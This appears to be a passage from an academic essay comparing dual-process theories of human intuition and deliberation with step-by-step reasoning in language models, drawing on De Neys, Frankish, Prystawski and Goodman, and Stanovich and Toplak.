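U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

In De Neys's model, deliberation starts when uncertainty (U) rises above a threshold and stops when it falls below it. Two intuitions with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8 give an uncertainty of 0.9, while strengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.2. De Neys admits that this is too simple, because two very weak intuitions would cause as much uncertainty as two strong ones. Multiplying U by both strengths would correct this. Frankish gives System 1 an even larger role, since on his theory it also produces each step of the deliberation.

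Some of the 34 commentaries published with De Neys's article defended exclusivity, for example in automatic responses to threats, while others described it as outdated. De Neys does not conclude that there is only one kind of thinking. An adult may remember that 3 × 10 is 30, while a child adds 10 + 10 + 10. They reach the same answer by different methods, so evidence against exclusivity does not settle whether intuition and deliberation differ in kind.

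Language models show the same overlap on easy problems, since ChatGPT-4 solved most of the bat and ball problems without written steps. On very long lists of A5 rotations, though, exclusivity holds if TC⁰ differs from NC¹, because a transformer then can't solve them without written steps. In this respect, the difference between the two modes would be sharper in a transformer than De Neys thinks it is in people, even though both modes use the same network.

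*Thinking fast, slow, and everywhere in between in humans and language models* (Prystawski and Goodman, 2025) reports an experiment supporting the view that fast and slow thinking in people differ in degree. The researchers taught 162 participants how neighbouring lights in a row of five were linked, then asked about every pair, giving half of the participants only five seconds per question. Time pressure lowered accuracy at all distances, and slightly more for neighbouring lights. The researchers had expected hurried participants to answer correctly about neighbouring lights and guess about distant ones, as if step-by-step reasoning had switched off.

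They suggest that hurried people still go through the steps but make more mistakes. Each light is either on or off, so two mistakes cancel out. If each step goes wrong with probability p, the chance of a correct answer after n steps is

P(correct) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2

With p = 0.1, this gives 90% for one step and 70% for four. With p = 0.3, it gives 70% and 51%. Prystawski and Goodman imitated the effect in a small transformer by taking its prediction from an earlier layer at each step, so that it took the same steps with less computation. The human experiment was limited because hurried participants were already closer to guessing, so their accuracy had less room to fall. The task also had no tempting wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether people switch modes on problems like the bat and ball, which provide most of the evidence for dual-process theory.

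### What would count as a second system?

The table applies five possible criteria to a reasoning model, and to people as Frankish describes them.

| Criterion | Reasoning model | People, on Frankish's theory |
|---|---|---|
| Separate parts | None found so far that do the reasoning only in writing | None that exist only for deliberation |
| Separate representations | Partly: words outside the network, vectors inside it | Partly: words and images, which System 1 interprets |
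| Separate learning | Partly: training can change one mode and largely spare the other, but in the same weights | Partly: people learn special techniques, but in the same brain |
| Working memory | The text stores results, but its capacity is far larger than a person's | Yes |
| Control over the other process | A learned policy chooses the steps, with no known separate controller | Learned habits guide the steps, and System 1 carries them out |

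The first criterion, having separate parts, is the only one a reasoning model clearly fails, and on Frankish's theory people fail it too. Anyone who insists on that criterion may therefore have to deny that people have a System 2.

Researchers who think language models need an additional component place the most weight on separate representations. Sun (2024), in *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, argues that language models capture human intuition and instinct, but that explicit thought also requires symbols, which a network's vectors don't adequately provide. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, uses complexity theory to reach a similar conclusion and cites models' failures in formal reasoning.

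Written tokens are symbols, and in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction they let a transformer simulate a Turing machine without a second component. A trained model may follow rules less reliably than that construction does, and a separate symbolic program might well do better. That would be a good engineering reason to add one, but it wouldn't show that a model needs one to deliberate.

We could learn the most from an experiment that tests the working memory criterion. Having to remember digits disrupts people's deliberation, but a model's earlier steps stay in the text, so making it write digits between steps would probably disrupt its reasoning less. If the digits disrupted it a lot, and mainly on problems that require written steps, chain-of-thought would resemble human working memory more closely than it now seems to.

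In *Defining features versus incidental correlates of Type 1 and Type 2 processing*, Stanovich and Toplak (2012) regard the ability to keep suppositions separate from beliefs as the key feature of Type 2 processing. A model can write "suppose the ball costs ten cents" and later reject the supposition. To test whether it really keeps the two separate, researchers could add false suppositions to a chain of thought and check whether they influence later answers that should not depend on them.

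Part of the dispute is about the word "system", since two people could agree on the result of every experiment and still disagree about whether a learned way of using shared machinery deserves the name. But the claim that the habits form one system can be tested. If a model uses the same habit to check a proof, a contract and a computer program, weakening that habit in mathematics should also weaken it in law and programming. If the model has instead learned hundreds of unrelated habits, "System 2" is only a name for the collection. Venhoff and colleagues' vectors for different kinds of step could help to test this, but so far the group has measured its hybrid models only on mathematics.
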